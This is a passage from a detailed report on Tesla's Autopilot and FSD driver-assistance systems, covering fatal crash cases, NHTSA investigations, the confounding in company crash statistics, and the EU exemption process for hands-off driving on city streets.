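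Judge Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. On 9 July, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the court to throw out or at least reduce the judgment, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The appeal was still pending as of 9 July, the latest update on the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026).

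The punitive damages seem more likely to be reduced or overturned than the finding of fault. The three states argue that Florida law caps them at three times the compensation, which would cut them to about $128 million and the total to about $170 million. Tesla also argues that there should be no punitive damages, or that they should be no larger than the compensation, which would cut the total to about $85 million. It points out that a Florida appeals court rejected punitive damages against it in 2025 in another Autopilot case, where Tesla says the evidence was nearly identical.

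Tesla and its supporters also warn that verdicts like this will make manufacturers abandon features that save lives. That could happen if juries punish companies for every safety function they leave out. The warning is a weaker argument against limits on where a feature can be used and by whom, since a manufacturer can add such limits and keep selling the feature. A Florida bill to limit manufacturers' liability for driver assistance stalled in committee in March 2026.

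### Arizona, 28 November 2023

A Tesla Model Y with FSD on hit Johna Story, 71, at high speed and killed her on a highway between Flagstaff and Phoenix. Low sun had already caused crashes there, and Story had stepped out of her vehicle to help direct traffic around the damaged cars. Hers was the first known pedestrian death involving FSD, according to Electrek's *Tesla settles lawsuit over fatal ‘Full Self-Driving’ pedestrian crash*.

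Bloomberg obtained video of the crash through public-records requests. According to the car news site Carscoops, direct sunlight obscured the road ahead, and signs of trouble were visible before the impact. The technology site Futurism reports that a man waved at the Tesla to stop and that the car veered left moments before it killed Story.

Story's daughter sued both Tesla and the driver. News of a settlement came in June 2026. Transport Topics' *Tesla settles lawsuit tied to fatal 2023 FSD crash in Arizona* quoted her lawyer as saying she was "happy to put this behind her". The parties did not disclose the terms, and a lawyer for Tesla did not respond to questions. Unlike in the Key Largo case, no jury will divide the fault between the driver and Tesla.

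People driving without FSD had crashed in the same glare, so an ordinary driver might also have hit Story. But a dazzled driver knows they can't see and can slow down, while someone supervising FSD may take the car's steady speed as a sign that its cameras are working well enough. The car therefore needs to detect when glare is impairing its cameras and warn the driver in time.

### Cameras that degrade without a warning

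NHTSA believes Teslas may be failing to do this. In October 2024 it began investigating four crashes in glare, fog or airborne dust, including the one that killed Story, according to its *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024). On 18 March 2026 it upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, EA26002, which covers an estimated 3,203,754 cars. NHTSA must complete that stage before it can seek a recall, according to KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes*.

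FSD relies entirely on cameras. Tesla began removing radar from its system in mid-2021 and introduced software, which NHTSA calls the degradation detection system, to recognise when the cameras can't see well enough. The alleged defect is that this software does not detect the problem or does not warn the driver properly. Sun glare may prevent the cameras from detecting a person in the road, and if the software also fails to detect the glare, the driver gets no warning.

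The evidence so far consists of nine crashes, in which one person died and another was injured. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that in the crashes the agency had reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or did not alert the driver, until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses to NHTSA revealed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each of them FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. NHTSA is also examining six more recent incidents.

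The count of nine crashes among 3.2 million cars is small and probably incomplete. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying crashes consistently, and the agency thinks this may have led to under-reporting. No one can calculate a crash rate without knowing how far people drive with FSD in glare or fog.

The timing of an alert greatly affects the speed of an impact. The table shows how fast a car would hit a stationary obstacle if the driver started braking 1.5 seconds after the alert and slowed at 7 m/s², as in hard braking on a dry road.

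| Alert before impact | Impact speed from 50 km/h | Impact speed from 105 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 50 km/h | 105 km/h |
| 2 s | 35 km/h | 92 km/h |
| 3 s | Stopped | 56 km/h |
| 4 s | Stopped | Stopped |

Those figures are optimistic, because many drivers take longer to respond and glare may keep them from seeing the obstacle too. Level 2 drivers are not guaranteed the ten seconds' notice that a Level 3 car normally gives. At city speeds, a slightly earlier alert could prevent a death, provided the person in the road is already in view.

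Tesla says it has dealt with the problem. Its executives said in April 2026 that it had changed the cameras on older cars and was working with NHTSA. According to NHTSA, Tesla had said a year earlier that a technique called direct photon counting eliminated the loss of vision caused by glare. In March 2026, the agency did not know when Tesla had deployed an update to its degradation detection software or which cars had it. Tesla had begun developing that update on 28 June 2024, seven months after Story died and the day after it submitted its report of her death.

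Tesla estimated that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes, so it would probably not have changed the other six. Tesla may have made more improvements since.

Bringing back radar would not completely solve the problem either. Radar can work through fog and dust, as Musk once pointed out, but the Mach-Es in the BlueCruise crashes had radar and still didn't brake for stationary cars.

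### What NHTSA asked Tesla in July

On 2 July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 requests for information, with answers due by 12 August. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asks how much time passes between each of four events: glare or fog comes into view, the software detects it, the software alerts the driver, and the software switches off. These intervals would show whether alerts come late because the software detects the problem slowly or because it delays the alert after detection.

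NHTSA also wants to know why Tesla made its "FSD Degraded" alert less noticeable. In 2024 Tesla changed the alert from red to yellow and removed the chime, which a driver could hear even while looking away. Tesla may have wanted to reduce false alarms. NHTSA has asked for any tests of how the change affected drivers' responses, and for everything related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us".

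Other requests concern what Tesla tells its customers. NHTSA lists 15 examples and asks whether each is accurate. When a user asked on X about texting while using FSD, Musk replied, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes". When a post described FSD struggling in fog, rain and direct sunlight, he wrote that it "can operate in all conditions". He also shared a video of a driver making espresso and leaning back out of reach of the steering wheel.

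A footnote on Tesla's website says that FSD requires active supervision and does not make the car autonomous. But a driver who believes FSD works in all conditions has little reason to take over in bright sun. NHTSA has not found that Tesla's statements about FSD caused any of the nine crashes. In the Key Largo crash, there was no evidence that McGee had seen Musk's claims about Autopilot, and he did not think they had influenced his decision to buy the car.

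If NHTSA seeks a recall, Tesla could probably do much of it with a software update. The agency's last investigation of Tesla to reach this stage led to two recalls and updates for every Tesla sold in the United States at the time, according to 凤凰网科技's *特斯拉就首例FSD行人致命事故达成和解，NHTSA调查持续深入* (2026). Software could make alerts earlier and louder, or slow the car in glare, but it can't restore detail that glare kept the camera from recording.

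### Red lights and wrong lanes

NHTSA opened a separate investigation, PE25012, in October 2025 after reports that cars using FSD had run red lights or driven in the wrong lane. The investigation covers 58 incidents, which led to more than a dozen crashes and fires and nearly two dozen injuries, according to Newsday's *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (2026).

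PE25012 began as a preliminary evaluation, a stage that lasted 17 months in the visibility investigation. In July 2026, Newsday reported no upgrade or recall.

These errors are more relevant to city streets than glare on a highway is. A driver can see a red light well in advance but can't easily tell whether the car will stop for it. From 50 km/h, a car needs 32 metres to stop if it brakes gently, at 3 m/s², and 14 metres if it brakes hard. A driver who waits to see whether the car starts to slow down therefore has about 1.3 seconds to notice that it hasn't and brake hard. If the driver brakes any later, the car will cross the stop line and may enter a crossing where people are walking on a green signal.

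A driver can avoid this by braking early at every light, but that gives up much of the convenience of FSD.

### The driver said FSD was on

In June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 sped down a residential street in Katy, Texas, at more than 70 mph, crossed a lawn and broke through the brick wall of a house. The car killed Martha Avila, 76, who was standing in the front room. The driver told police that FSD was on.

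Before investigators had reported their findings, Marquette Law School's *Yet Another Fatal "Autopilot" Crash* (2026) compared the crash with the one in Key Largo, because both cars had driven straight off the road into a large, visible object. The post raised automation complacency as a possible explanation but noted that nobody had yet determined what the driver was doing.

On 15 July the NTSB reported that he had pressed the accelerator all the way down, which overrode FSD. The software is therefore unlikely to have caused the car's speed, but the finding does not explain why he pressed the pedal. McGee had also pressed the accelerator, but by no more than 20 per cent, and both sides agreed that Autopilot was still partly engaged as he approached the junction.

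A driver's account is therefore weak evidence of what the automation was doing. Drivers may be mistaken about whether a system is on, and they have a reason to blame it. The car's own record is better evidence, but a crash officially counted as "with FSD engaged" may have happened after FSD was off. In EA26002, NHTSA counts a crash if FSD was on at any time in the 15 seconds before it. This rule prevents a manufacturer from excluding crashes in which the system switched off at the last moment, as Autopilot did in Key Largo, but it also includes crashes in which the driver took over and then made a mistake.

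The public often can't check which kind of crash occurred. In *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, Hill and Parkinson (November 2026) found three more fatal US crashes in federal filings that listed Autopilot or FSD as engaged, but the records were redacted.

Even less is known about cyclists. NHTSA's definition of a crash includes collisions with cyclists, but its summaries of the visibility investigation describe only a pedestrian death and crashes involving other vehicles. The closest case is a 2024 crash near Seattle in which a Tesla using FSD killed a motorcyclist (Fortune, 2024). Motorcycles are as narrow as bicycles from behind but usually travel at the speed of traffic, so the crash is weak evidence of how FSD or its drivers handle a slow cyclist at the edge of a lane.

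## Do these systems reduce crashes? Company data and independent studies

Finding out whether driver assistance does more good than harm requires comparing crash rates (crashes per distance driven) for cars with the automation on and similar cars without it. Investigations of individual crashes cannot show this because they leave out the crashes that were avoided. Tesla has published crash rates for FSD that look very favourable, but independent studies of other Level 2 systems have found little or no benefit.

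### How a useless system can appear to halve crashes

Suppose that motorways have one crash per million kilometres and streets have four, whether or not the automation is on. Drivers use the automation mainly on motorways.

| | On motorways | On streets | Crashes per million km |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assisted driving | 90% | 10% | 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.3 |
| Manual driving | 40% | 60% | 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 4 = 2.8 |

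The crash rate with the automation on is less than half the manual rate here, even though the automation has no effect. The difference comes from confounding, because the type of road affects both whether drivers use the automation and how likely they are to crash.

These numbers are invented, but the real difference between roads is nearly as large. According to Cicchino (2024), in *Convenience or safety system?*, interstates accounted for 26 per cent of the miles driven in the United States in 2021 but only 10 per cent of the crashes. Other roads therefore had about three times as many crashes per mile. Cicchino also cites a study in which Goodall adjusted Tesla's Autopilot figures for the amount of freeway driving, which narrowed the gap between driving with and without Autopilot.

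### Tesla's figures for FSD

Tesla's *Article 39*, an online dashboard, sets out the company's evidence for European approval of FSD. Its main crash data come from North America between January and October 2025. Owners of cars with Tesla's newest hardware drove 1.9 billion miles (3.1 billion km) with FSD on, 63 per cent of it on highways. The main comparison group is Teslas driven manually with active safety features such as automatic emergency braking. These cars covered 25 billion miles, 46 per cent of it on highways.

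Tesla counts a crash as major if it sets off an airbag or another restraint that can't be reset. A minor crash sets off neither but changes the car's speed by at least 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds. Either kind counts as an FSD crash if FSD was on at any point in the five seconds before it.

The dashboard separates four types of road, which avoids the simplest form of confounding. Arterials are main through roads, urban collectors are the busier streets within towns, and local access roads are mostly residential and service streets. The table shows major crashes per million miles.

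| Road | FSD, North America | Manual, North America | Manual, Europe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 0.118 | 0.213 | 0.117 |
| Arterial | 0.144 | 0.459 | 0.252 |
| Urban collector | 0.383 | 0.760 | 0.454 |
| Local access | 0.597 | 0.999 | 0.619 |

In North America, the rate with FSD is 40 to 69 per cent lower, depending on the road, and all four differences are statistically significant. Minor crash rates are 48 to 59 per cent lower.

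Across all roads combined, FSD's rate of major crashes is 61 per cent below the manual rate. The gap shrinks to 48 per cent if we give FSD the same mix of roads as manual driving, so road type alone cannot explain Tesla's result.

Other differences between FSD and manual driving might explain the lower crash rate. Tesla acknowledges that it could not adjust for traffic, weather, time of day or how complicated the driving was, and that readers should treat the results "not as causal estimates from a randomized experiment". Suppose that, with or without FSD, quiet streets have two crashes per million kilometres and busy ones have six. If drivers cover 80 per cent of their FSD kilometres on quiet streets but split their manual driving evenly, the overall rates are 2.8 with FSD and 4 without it. FSD would appear to prevent 30 per cent of crashes even though it made no difference on either type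 of street.

The cars and drivers in the two groups may also differ. In its crash comparison, Tesla limited the FSD group to cars with its newest hardware but does not appear to have done the same for the manual group. People who use FSD may be more careful or less careful than other Tesla owners.

The results for local streets are based on only 49 major crashes with FSD. The FSD crash rate on these streets rose during 2025, from 0.24 per million miles in the first quarter to 1.16 in October, the last month covered, when it was slightly above the manual rate of 1.03. The increase may not be a lasting trend, because there were only four crashes in the first quarter and 15 in October. Tesla points to improvement since 2024, but these figures do not support a claim of steady improvement.

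The European column is harder to interpret because it compares two continents as well as two ways of driving, and manual driving is safer in Europe. On local streets, FSD's crash rate in North America was 4 per cent lower than that of Europeans driving Teslas manually, a difference that could easily be due to chance. FSD might do better on European streets than on American ones, or it might do worse because the streets are unfamiliar, so the figure is not good evidence of whether FSD would be safer than manual driving in Europe.

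Tesla has since released figures from European customers. The car site zecar reports a claim that driving with FSD was 5.2 times safer than driving a Tesla manually between 10 April and 26 July 2026, and advises caution until someone outside Tesla has checked it. Basenor's *Tesla Drops Massive FSD Safety Dataset Ahead of Oct 6 EU Vote* (2026) gives a later figure of 4.1 times, over 100 million km in five countries. At the dashboard's European rates, manual driving over that distance would have led to about 18 major crashes. If the 4.1 figure refers to major crashes, it would be based on about four crashes with FSD.

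### Comparing new cars with old ones

The largest difference Tesla reports is between FSD and Teslas without active safety features, with FSD's rate of major crashes 71 to 90 per cent lower. Koopman points out in *New Tesla FSD safety data* that the Teslas without these features were built before 2014 and are not new cars with the features turned off. The comparison therefore combines any effect of FSD with the effects of emergency braking and a decade of other improvements.

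Tesla argues that the cars are representative because the average American car is more than 12 years old. The comparison may help someone deciding whether to replace an old car, but not a regulator deciding whether to allow FSD in a new car that already has emergency braking.

Researchers cited in IBTimes UK's *Tesla's '7 Times Safer' FSD Claim Under Fire* say Tesla based some of its public safety claims on comparing serious crashes in its cars with national statistics that also include minor ones. This would make FSD look safer even if it had no effect.

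### Pedestrians and cyclists are mostly missing

The dashboard gives no crash rate for pedestrians or cyclists on any type of road, and its definition of a crash would probably exclude many collisions with them, because a pedestrian is too light to slow a car much. If a two-tonne car hits a 75 kg person at 50 km/h, the impact reduces the car's speed by about 2 km/h. Hard braking during the same 150 milliseconds would bring the total to about 7 km/h, still below Tesla's threshold of an 8 km/h speed change. Even a fatal collision of this kind would count as neither major nor minor unless it set off an airbag or a similar device.

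The dashboard also includes how often emergency braking activated, which could capture near misses with pedestrians. In North America, it activated 84 per cent less often on local streets with FSD on than in manual driving. In Europe, Tesla's trained drivers testing FSD had 683 activations per million miles on local streets, slightly more than the 654 among owners driving manually. The European FSD rate is based on only 37 activations over 54,000 miles, so the true rate could be well above or below the manual one. A low rate also does not necessarily mean fewer near misses, because emergency braking does not activate for a pedestrian the car fails to detect.

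The most direct evidence comes from 611 test drives on fixed routes in Amsterdam, Barcelona, Copenhagen, Munich, Paris and Rome. Each time the car reached a junction, crosswalk or other listed feature, it passed only if the safety driver didn't need to intervene.

| Feature | Tests | Interventions | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crosswalk | 47,474 | 161 | 99.7% |
| Giving way at a bike lane | 7,108 | 10 | 99.9% |
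| Giving way at a pavement | 4,202 | 5 | 99.9% |
| Traffic light | 34,024 | 846 | 97.5% |
| All features | about 233,000 | about 2,270 | 99.0% |

A 99 per cent pass rate can still mean several failures per drive when each drive contains hundreds of tests. The drives lasted about an hour and averaged nearly four recorded interventions each, though the same intervention may be counted under more than one feature. Interventions at crosswalks occurred about once every four drives.

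Many of the passes may also have been easy. One set of 16 drives in the rain produced 704 crosswalk tests, or 44 per drive, which suggests that every crosswalk on the route counted as a test, whether or not anyone was crossing. A pass rate for only the crosswalks where someone was stepping into the road would be more informative.

Tesla reports no safety-critical events on these routes, and no crashes caused by FSD in about a million miles of European testing. But at the dashboard's rates, ordinary Tesla owners driving manually would be expected to have only about 0.25 major crashes over the same distance and mix of roads. Tesla's trained drivers also had no crashes in two million miles of manual driving.

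### Crashes the driver prevented

A crash rate for a Level 2 system measures the car and its driver together. If FSD drives towards a cyclist and the driver brakes in time, the mile still counts as crash-free driving with FSD.

Suppose that once every 10,000 miles, the automation makes an error that would injure someone unless the driver stepped in. If drivers catch 999 of every 1,000 errors, there is one injury per 10 million miles, but if they catch only 990, there are ten. A small drop in attention can therefore multiply injuries tenfold even if the software stays the same. Past crash rates may not hold if drivers become less attentive or new rules let them take their hands off the wheel.

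Tesla argues that FSD should not be judged only by how well it carries out manoeuvres, because the driver and the monitoring system are part of the design. That is reasonable for assessing how safe the combination has been. But it also means that crash rates for the combination cannot show that FSD needs less supervision.

Interventions also move risky driving from the FSD group to the manual group. A driver who turns FSD off before a crowded school crossing does the hardest part of the trip manually. If they hit a child eight seconds later, Tesla counts a manual crash. Under Tesla's five-second rule, as under NHTSA's 15-second rule, a crash can also count against FSD when it resulted from a mistake the driver made after taking over.

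### What insurers and independent researchers found

The main independent evidence comes from IIHS and its partner, the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), which analyses insurance claims. Both evaluate crash-avoidance features such as emergency braking, which most drivers leave on all the time, separately from partial automation, which most drivers use only occasionally. Cars with partial automation usually have emergency braking too, so comparing them with cars that have neither would make it look as though the automation had prevented crashes that emergency braking prevented.

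HLDI studied 2017–19 Nissan Rogues and 2013–17 BMWs and Minis. According to IIHS (2024), Rogues with collision warning and emergency braking had 8 per cent fewer claims for damage to other people's vehicles and property. Adding adaptive cruise control or Nissan's partial automation brought no further reduction. BMWs and Minis had 13 per cent fewer claims with warning and braking, and 25 per cent fewer when they also had adaptive cruise control. Adding partial automation to these cars brought no statistically significant further reduction.

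Insurance claims do not record the type of road, so minor crashes in town could have hidden a benefit on motorways. Cicchino therefore used police crash reports from 17 states between 2013 and 2022, along with odometer readings. She studied rear-end and lane-departure crashes, which partial automation seemed most likely to prevent. She compared these crashes on motorways and similar roads with those on roads with limits of 35 mph or less, where drivers would seldom use the system.

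Cicchino found that Rogues with partial automation had 26 per cent fewer rear-end crashes on motorways than those with emergency braking alone, and 43 per cent fewer on slow roads. The system is mostly off on slow roads, so it can't be responsible for a larger reduction there than on motorways, where drivers use it. Something else about the cars or their owners probably explains much of the difference.

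Better headlights are one possible explanation for the reduction in crashes in which a car left its lane. Rogues with partial automation were more likely to have them, and the reduction on motorways was 43 per cent in the dark, compared with 25 per cent overall. For the BMWs and Minis, partial automation had no significant effect on these crashes. IIHS's president, David Harkey, called partial automation "a convenience feature like power windows or heated seats".

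These studies are good evidence that emergency braking prevents crashes but weaker evidence that partial automation does not, because the researchers knew which cars had the system but not whether it was on. Owners in the Subaru study used Level 2 for about 15 per cent of their distance. At that level of use, a system that halved the crash rate while it was on would reduce total crashes by only 7.5 per cent, assuming the rate was otherwise the same everywhere. A reduction that small is easy to miss. The cars are also old, and their systems could not turn at junctions or respond to traffic lights as FSD does. The results therefore don't contradict Tesla's, but they show how a large apparent benefit can come from something other than automation.

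Evidence for the crash-avoidance features has continued to grow. IIHS's *Safety benefits stack up from driver assistance features* (2026) reports an HLDI study of 2015–23 Mazdas in which the benefits increased as cars combined more features. The University of Michigan's transport research institute, UMTRI (2026), describes a study by the university and General Motors that is more relevant to city streets. The study matched about 12 million GM vehicles from model years 2020–24 to more than 700,000 police-reported crashes in 18 states and found that automatic braking for pedestrians reduced pedestrian-injury crashes by 35 per cent.

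The researchers used crashes that the feature should not affect, such as being hit from behind, to estimate how much the cars were on the road. If cars without pedestrian braking injure 100 pedestrians for every 1,000 times they are hit from behind, and cars with it injure 65, the estimated reduction is 35 per cent. This calculation does not require knowing how far the cars travelled. The method fails if the feature changes the number of comparison crashes, for example if sudden braking causes more cars to be hit from behind.

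Research on GM's partial automation is less conclusive. In *Results from a Large-Scale Telematic Field Study of a Level 2 System*, LeBlanc found that cars braked hard less often and made 54 to 75 per cent fewer lane changes with Super Cruise on. Both changes could make driving safer, but a study by Leslie and colleagues, which Cicchino cites, found no meaningful difference in motorway crash risk between GM cars with and without Super Cruise.

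### Why US crash reports cannot give a rate

Since 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order has required manufacturers to report certain crashes in which a Level 2 system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash. The order covers crashes that kill someone, send someone to hospital, involve a pedestrian or cyclist, set off an airbag or leave a vehicle needing a tow.

The order doesn't require manufacturers to report how far people drive with the systems on. A company with 100 crashes in a billion miles has a lower crash rate than one with 20 in ten million, but it would look worse on crash counts alone.

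The number of reports also varies widely between manufacturers. The NTSB found that Tesla had submitted 2,439 reports by December 2025, about 85 per cent of the total, while nine manufacturers had submitted fewer than ten each. Tesla's cars send crash data to the company automatically, and 83 per cent of its reports came from this data. Ford's data system did not transmit whether an airbag had gone off. Ford learned of the fatal BlueCruise crash in San Antonio almost two weeks later, from an online forum, and of the Philadelphia crash about a month later, when the NTSB asked about it.

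Tesla's large share and other companies' low numbers are therefore not evidence of how safe their cars are. The NTSB concluded that the database probably misses some Level 2 crashes. It asked NHTSA to require new Level 2 cars to automatically notify their manufacturer of any crash that meets the reporting rules. That would make the counts more complete but would not supply the missing data on distance driven. A system triggered by airbags could still miss a collision with a pedestrian.

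Level 4 robotaxis should be easier to compare with human drivers, because no driver chooses when to switch the automation on or corrects its mistakes. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) still describes the comparison as challenging, largely because robotaxi crashes and human drivers' crashes are reported differently.

### Measuring the effect on people outside the car

A useful study would count every collision with a pedestrian or cyclist, including those that barely slow the car. Police and hospital records could help find collisions that the car's sensors miss. Researchers would also need the distance driven on each type of street, the time and weather, and a record of whether the automation was on for at least 30 seconds before each crash. Video would help them judge which interventions prevented an injury.

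The best way to account for drivers choosing when to use the automation would be to make it available on randomly chosen days, as the Utah researchers did with their automation-free days. The study would then compare all driving on days with and without access, including trips on which drivers left the system off. A crash just after a driver took over would still be included in the total for days with access.

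Europe's staggered approvals offer a weaker alternative. According to EVWire (2026), FSD became available in the Netherlands on 10 April 2026 and in Lithuania, Estonia, Denmark and Belgium between 20 May and 10 June. Researchers could check whether, after each date, Teslas injured fewer people than similar cars without FSD, although the gaps between the dates are short.

Either study would need a lot of driving. Suppose manual drivers injure a pedestrian or cyclist once every 10 million km on city streets. Researchers would need about 470 million km in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a halving of that rate, and about 3.5 billion km in each group to have the same chance of detecting a 20 per cent reduction. Tesla's customers drove about 810 million km with FSD on urban collectors and local streets in the ten months the dashboard covers, so the company may already have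 enough driving to detect a large effect on pedestrian and cyclist injuries, if it can identify the collisions.

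## Europe's approval of hands-off assisted driving on city streets

European regulators have had to judge FSD without a study of that kind. On 10 April 2026 the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved it for Dutch roads, including city streets, and allowed drivers to take their hands off the wheel, which the ordinary rules for Level 2 cars do not permit in town. EU countries may vote on 15 December on extending the approval to the whole bloc.

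### What the ordinary rules allow on each type of road

UN Regulation 171 requires Level 2 cars to check that drivers are paying attention. It also determines where drivers may let go of the wheel and where the car may make a system-initiated manoeuvre, meaning a lane change or turn that it starts without the driver's command or confirmation.

The regulation's original text did not allow system-initiated manoeuvres or hands-off driving. The first amendments, called the 01 series, introduced these manoeuvres and let some cars skip the request to hold the wheel, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Tesla needed an exemption to combine the two even on motorways, so the amendments apparently did not let cars do both at once. BMW Group says that under the regulation, its iX3 can drive hands-off on a motorway and suggest a lane change, which the driver confirms with a glance in the wing mirror. It can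 also stop at red lights in town and drive off again.

The 02 series goes further. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a Brussels road safety campaign group, explained the draft in its *Briefing* (2026). The table compares each version with what Tesla requested.

| | Motorways | Towns and rural roads |
|---|---|---|
| Original text | Hands on; driver starts or confirms manoeuvres | Same |
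| 01 series (binding since September 2025) | Hands-off driving or system-initiated manoeuvres, apparently not both | Hands on; driver starts or confirms manoeuvres |
| 02 series (adopted June 2026) | Hands-off driving with system-initiated manoeuvres | System-initiated manoeuvres, but only with hands on |
| Tesla's request | Hands-off driving with system-initiated manoeuvres | Hands-off driving with system-initiated manoeuvres |

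GlobalAutoRegs records that a UN working party amended the draft after ETSC described it. The amended draft seems to have kept the hands-on condition for towns, because in late April ETSC was still describing Tesla's system as going beyond the coming rules. GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* confirms that the rules were adopted.

The 02 series is not yet in force. Milwaukee Sun's *Mercedes gets approval for assisted driving on city streets* gives January 2027 as the expected date. New UN vehicle rules take effect unless a blocking minority of countries objects within six months, and the EU then publishes them in its Official Journal (European Commission, 2025).

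Experts are discussing a May 2026 proposal, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, to extend hands-off driving to "highway-like" roads, though not to city streets. Highway-like roads have at least two lanes, a speed limit of 80 km/h or more and a physical barrier between directions, with no junctions or marked crossings at road level. Unlike motorways, these roads are open to pedestrians and cyclists, so the proposal adds a test with a bicycle travelling along the road.

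### An exemption for Tesla

Tesla's route around these limits was Article 39 of Regulation (EU) 2018/858, the EU's law on vehicle approval. It lets a country approve new technology that conflicts with the existing rules if the technology is as safe as those rules require. The procedure has four steps:

1. A national authority grants a provisional approval, valid only in its own country.
2. Other member states may recognise that approval for their own roads.
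3. The European Commission drafts an EU-wide authorisation, and member states vote on it in the Technical Committee on Motor Vehicles.
4. If they accept it, the approval applies in every member state. If they reject it, the provisional approval lapses after six months, along with the national approvals that depend on it.

Ford had already used Article 39 for hands-off driving with BlueCruise, but only on motorways.

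Tesla argues that FSD does not fit the regulation because the neural network that drives the car learned by imitating human drivers, whereas the regulation sets fixed rules for each manoeuvre. Tesla asked for five exemptions from the 01 series. Two would let the car make system-initiated manoeuvres on motorways and other roads without asking the driver to hold the wheel, as long as the camera can monitor the driver. Another would let the car corner harder than the regulation allows.

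The remaining two affect the safety of people in the street more directly. Tesla wanted the car to be able to start a manoeuvre regardless of what the monitoring system had detected about the driver, even during a warning to pay attention. This would allow a car to begin turning across a cycle lane while warning the driver to look up.

Tesla's main evidence that this would be safe comes from 513 million lane changes in North America. The car had issued a driver monitoring warning in the seven seconds before 2.5 per cent of them, and a request to look at the road before 0.6 per cent. Tesla takes these rates as a sign that drivers were attentive, but 2.5 per cent is about 13 million lane changes, and the count excludes lapses that the camera missed.

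Tesla also reports that in over 90 per cent of lane changes in European tests, drivers checked a mirror, a side window or the car's screen before the car crossed the line. These were Tesla's own test drivers, and the figure counts a look at the screen alone as a check, even though the screen would not show a cyclist the cameras missed.

The last exemption would let the car keep up with traffic by exceeding the speed limit it had detected. Tesla examined 708 European samples in which the car did so. In 98 per cent of the high-speed cases, it drove no faster than the median speed of the vehicles around it. This is reasonable evidence that the car fits in with other traffic, which matters on a motorway, but fitting in does little to help a person trying to cross a street where everyone is speeding.

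### Why the Dutch authority said yes

RDW, which issues about 50,000 type approvals a year for vehicles and components, tested FSD for more than a year and a half on its own track and on public roads. It treated FSD as another driver assistance system and emphasises that the car is not self-driving and that the driver remains responsible. Drivers may take their hands off the wheel but must be able to grip it immediately. Sensors monitor their eyes and check whether their hands are available. If a driver keeps ignoring the warnings, the car temporarily blocks the system.

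RDW concluded that using FSD correctly "makes a positive contribution to road safety". It also said that continuous, strict monitoring makes FSD safer than other driver assistance systems.

The second claim is plausible for older cars that check only for a hand on the wheel. But RDW's explanation gives no figures for it, and better monitoring isn't the only difference between the systems. FSD also does more of the driving than most of the others, so the driver has less to do and more to supervise. Eye monitoring also can't detect a driver who watches the road but waits for the car to act, as some did in the Volvo experiment.

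The first claim applies only to drivers who use the system "correctly". A system that is safe when the driver always pays attention can still be dangerous in the hands of the people who buy it. RDW has to assess how people will use the car in practice, but its explanation does not describe any test of ordinary owners over weeks or months.

RDW also says that the European and American versions of FSD are not comparable, because they have different software and functions. American drivers can choose from five driving modes, from the slow "Sloth" to the aggressive "Mad Max". Tesla does not offer these modes in Europe, where it has provided Contextual Max Speed, which adjusts to the flow of traffic, and Speed Offset, which lets the driver set a margin above the limit. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own cars and regulators check them afterwards, while European authorities must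 approve a car before anyone can sell it.

If the two versions differ as much as RDW says, problems in America may not occur in Europe, but Europe also can't rely on American safety records. Most of the driving in Tesla's application took place in North America, and the figures on warnings before lane changes come from the North American monitoring system. The case for approval therefore depends heavily on RDW's own tests, and RDW has published little about them.

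### From one country to twelve

Lithuania and Estonia recognised the Dutch approval first, while the Belgian region of Flanders authorised a test programme and Greece announced a bill, according to Connected Automated Driving's *ETSC urges EU Member States to take a precautionary approach* (2026). Belgium and Denmark followed on 10 June.

The countries had different reasons for recognising it, and some had doubts. *Sweden may block EU approval of Tesla's self-driving software* (Vimal, 2026) reports that an Estonian official raised worries about speeding but said the country had approved FSD because the driver remains responsible. Denmark's road authority said much the same about speed limits. The Danish motoring association FDM found what it called a serious error in how the system behaved (ETSC, 2026).

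Making the driver responsible determines who pays the fine, but it does not make the driver notice any sooner that the car is going too fast or has failed to detect a cyclist.

In October Tesla renamed its Full Self-Driving system Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe. The new name describes a Level 2 system much better. It may also help correct new customers' beliefs about the system, although people who have used it for months probably judge it more by how it drives than by its name.

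On 20 November, Italy became the twelfth European country to allow the system, by the count in Auto.it's *Tesla Assisted Driving è disponibile anche in Italia* (2026). Italy is the most populous of the twelve.

### The dispute over speeding

The most specific objection came from Sweden, whose Transport Administration wrote to the EU committee in April that letting automated systems routinely break speed limits "risks undermining both the legal framework and the expected safety benefits". It recommended a vote against FSD unless Tesla removed the function. In June a spokesperson said they understood that Sweden's representative would vote yes only on that condition, according to Claims Journal's *Sweden May Oppose Tesla's Supervised Self-Driving Tech in Europe Over Speeding Concerns* (2026). The Swedish Transport Agency, a separate body that represents Sweden on the committee, said it was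 still deciding. Finland and Norway also raised concerns, but Norway is not in the EU and has no vote.

In September, ETSC (2026) went further and said that Speed Offset breached UN and EU rules. It asked member states to reject both Speed Offset and Contextual Max Speed.

After pressure from France, Germany and others, Tesla cut the maximum offset from 50 per cent to 10 per cent. The offset now also returns to zero each time the driver starts the car, so drivers don't speed because of a setting they have forgotten.

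The cut makes a large difference in town. The table assumes a street with a 50 km/h limit where the full offset is available, a pedestrian who steps out 30 metres ahead, and a driver who responds after one second and then brakes at 7 m/s².

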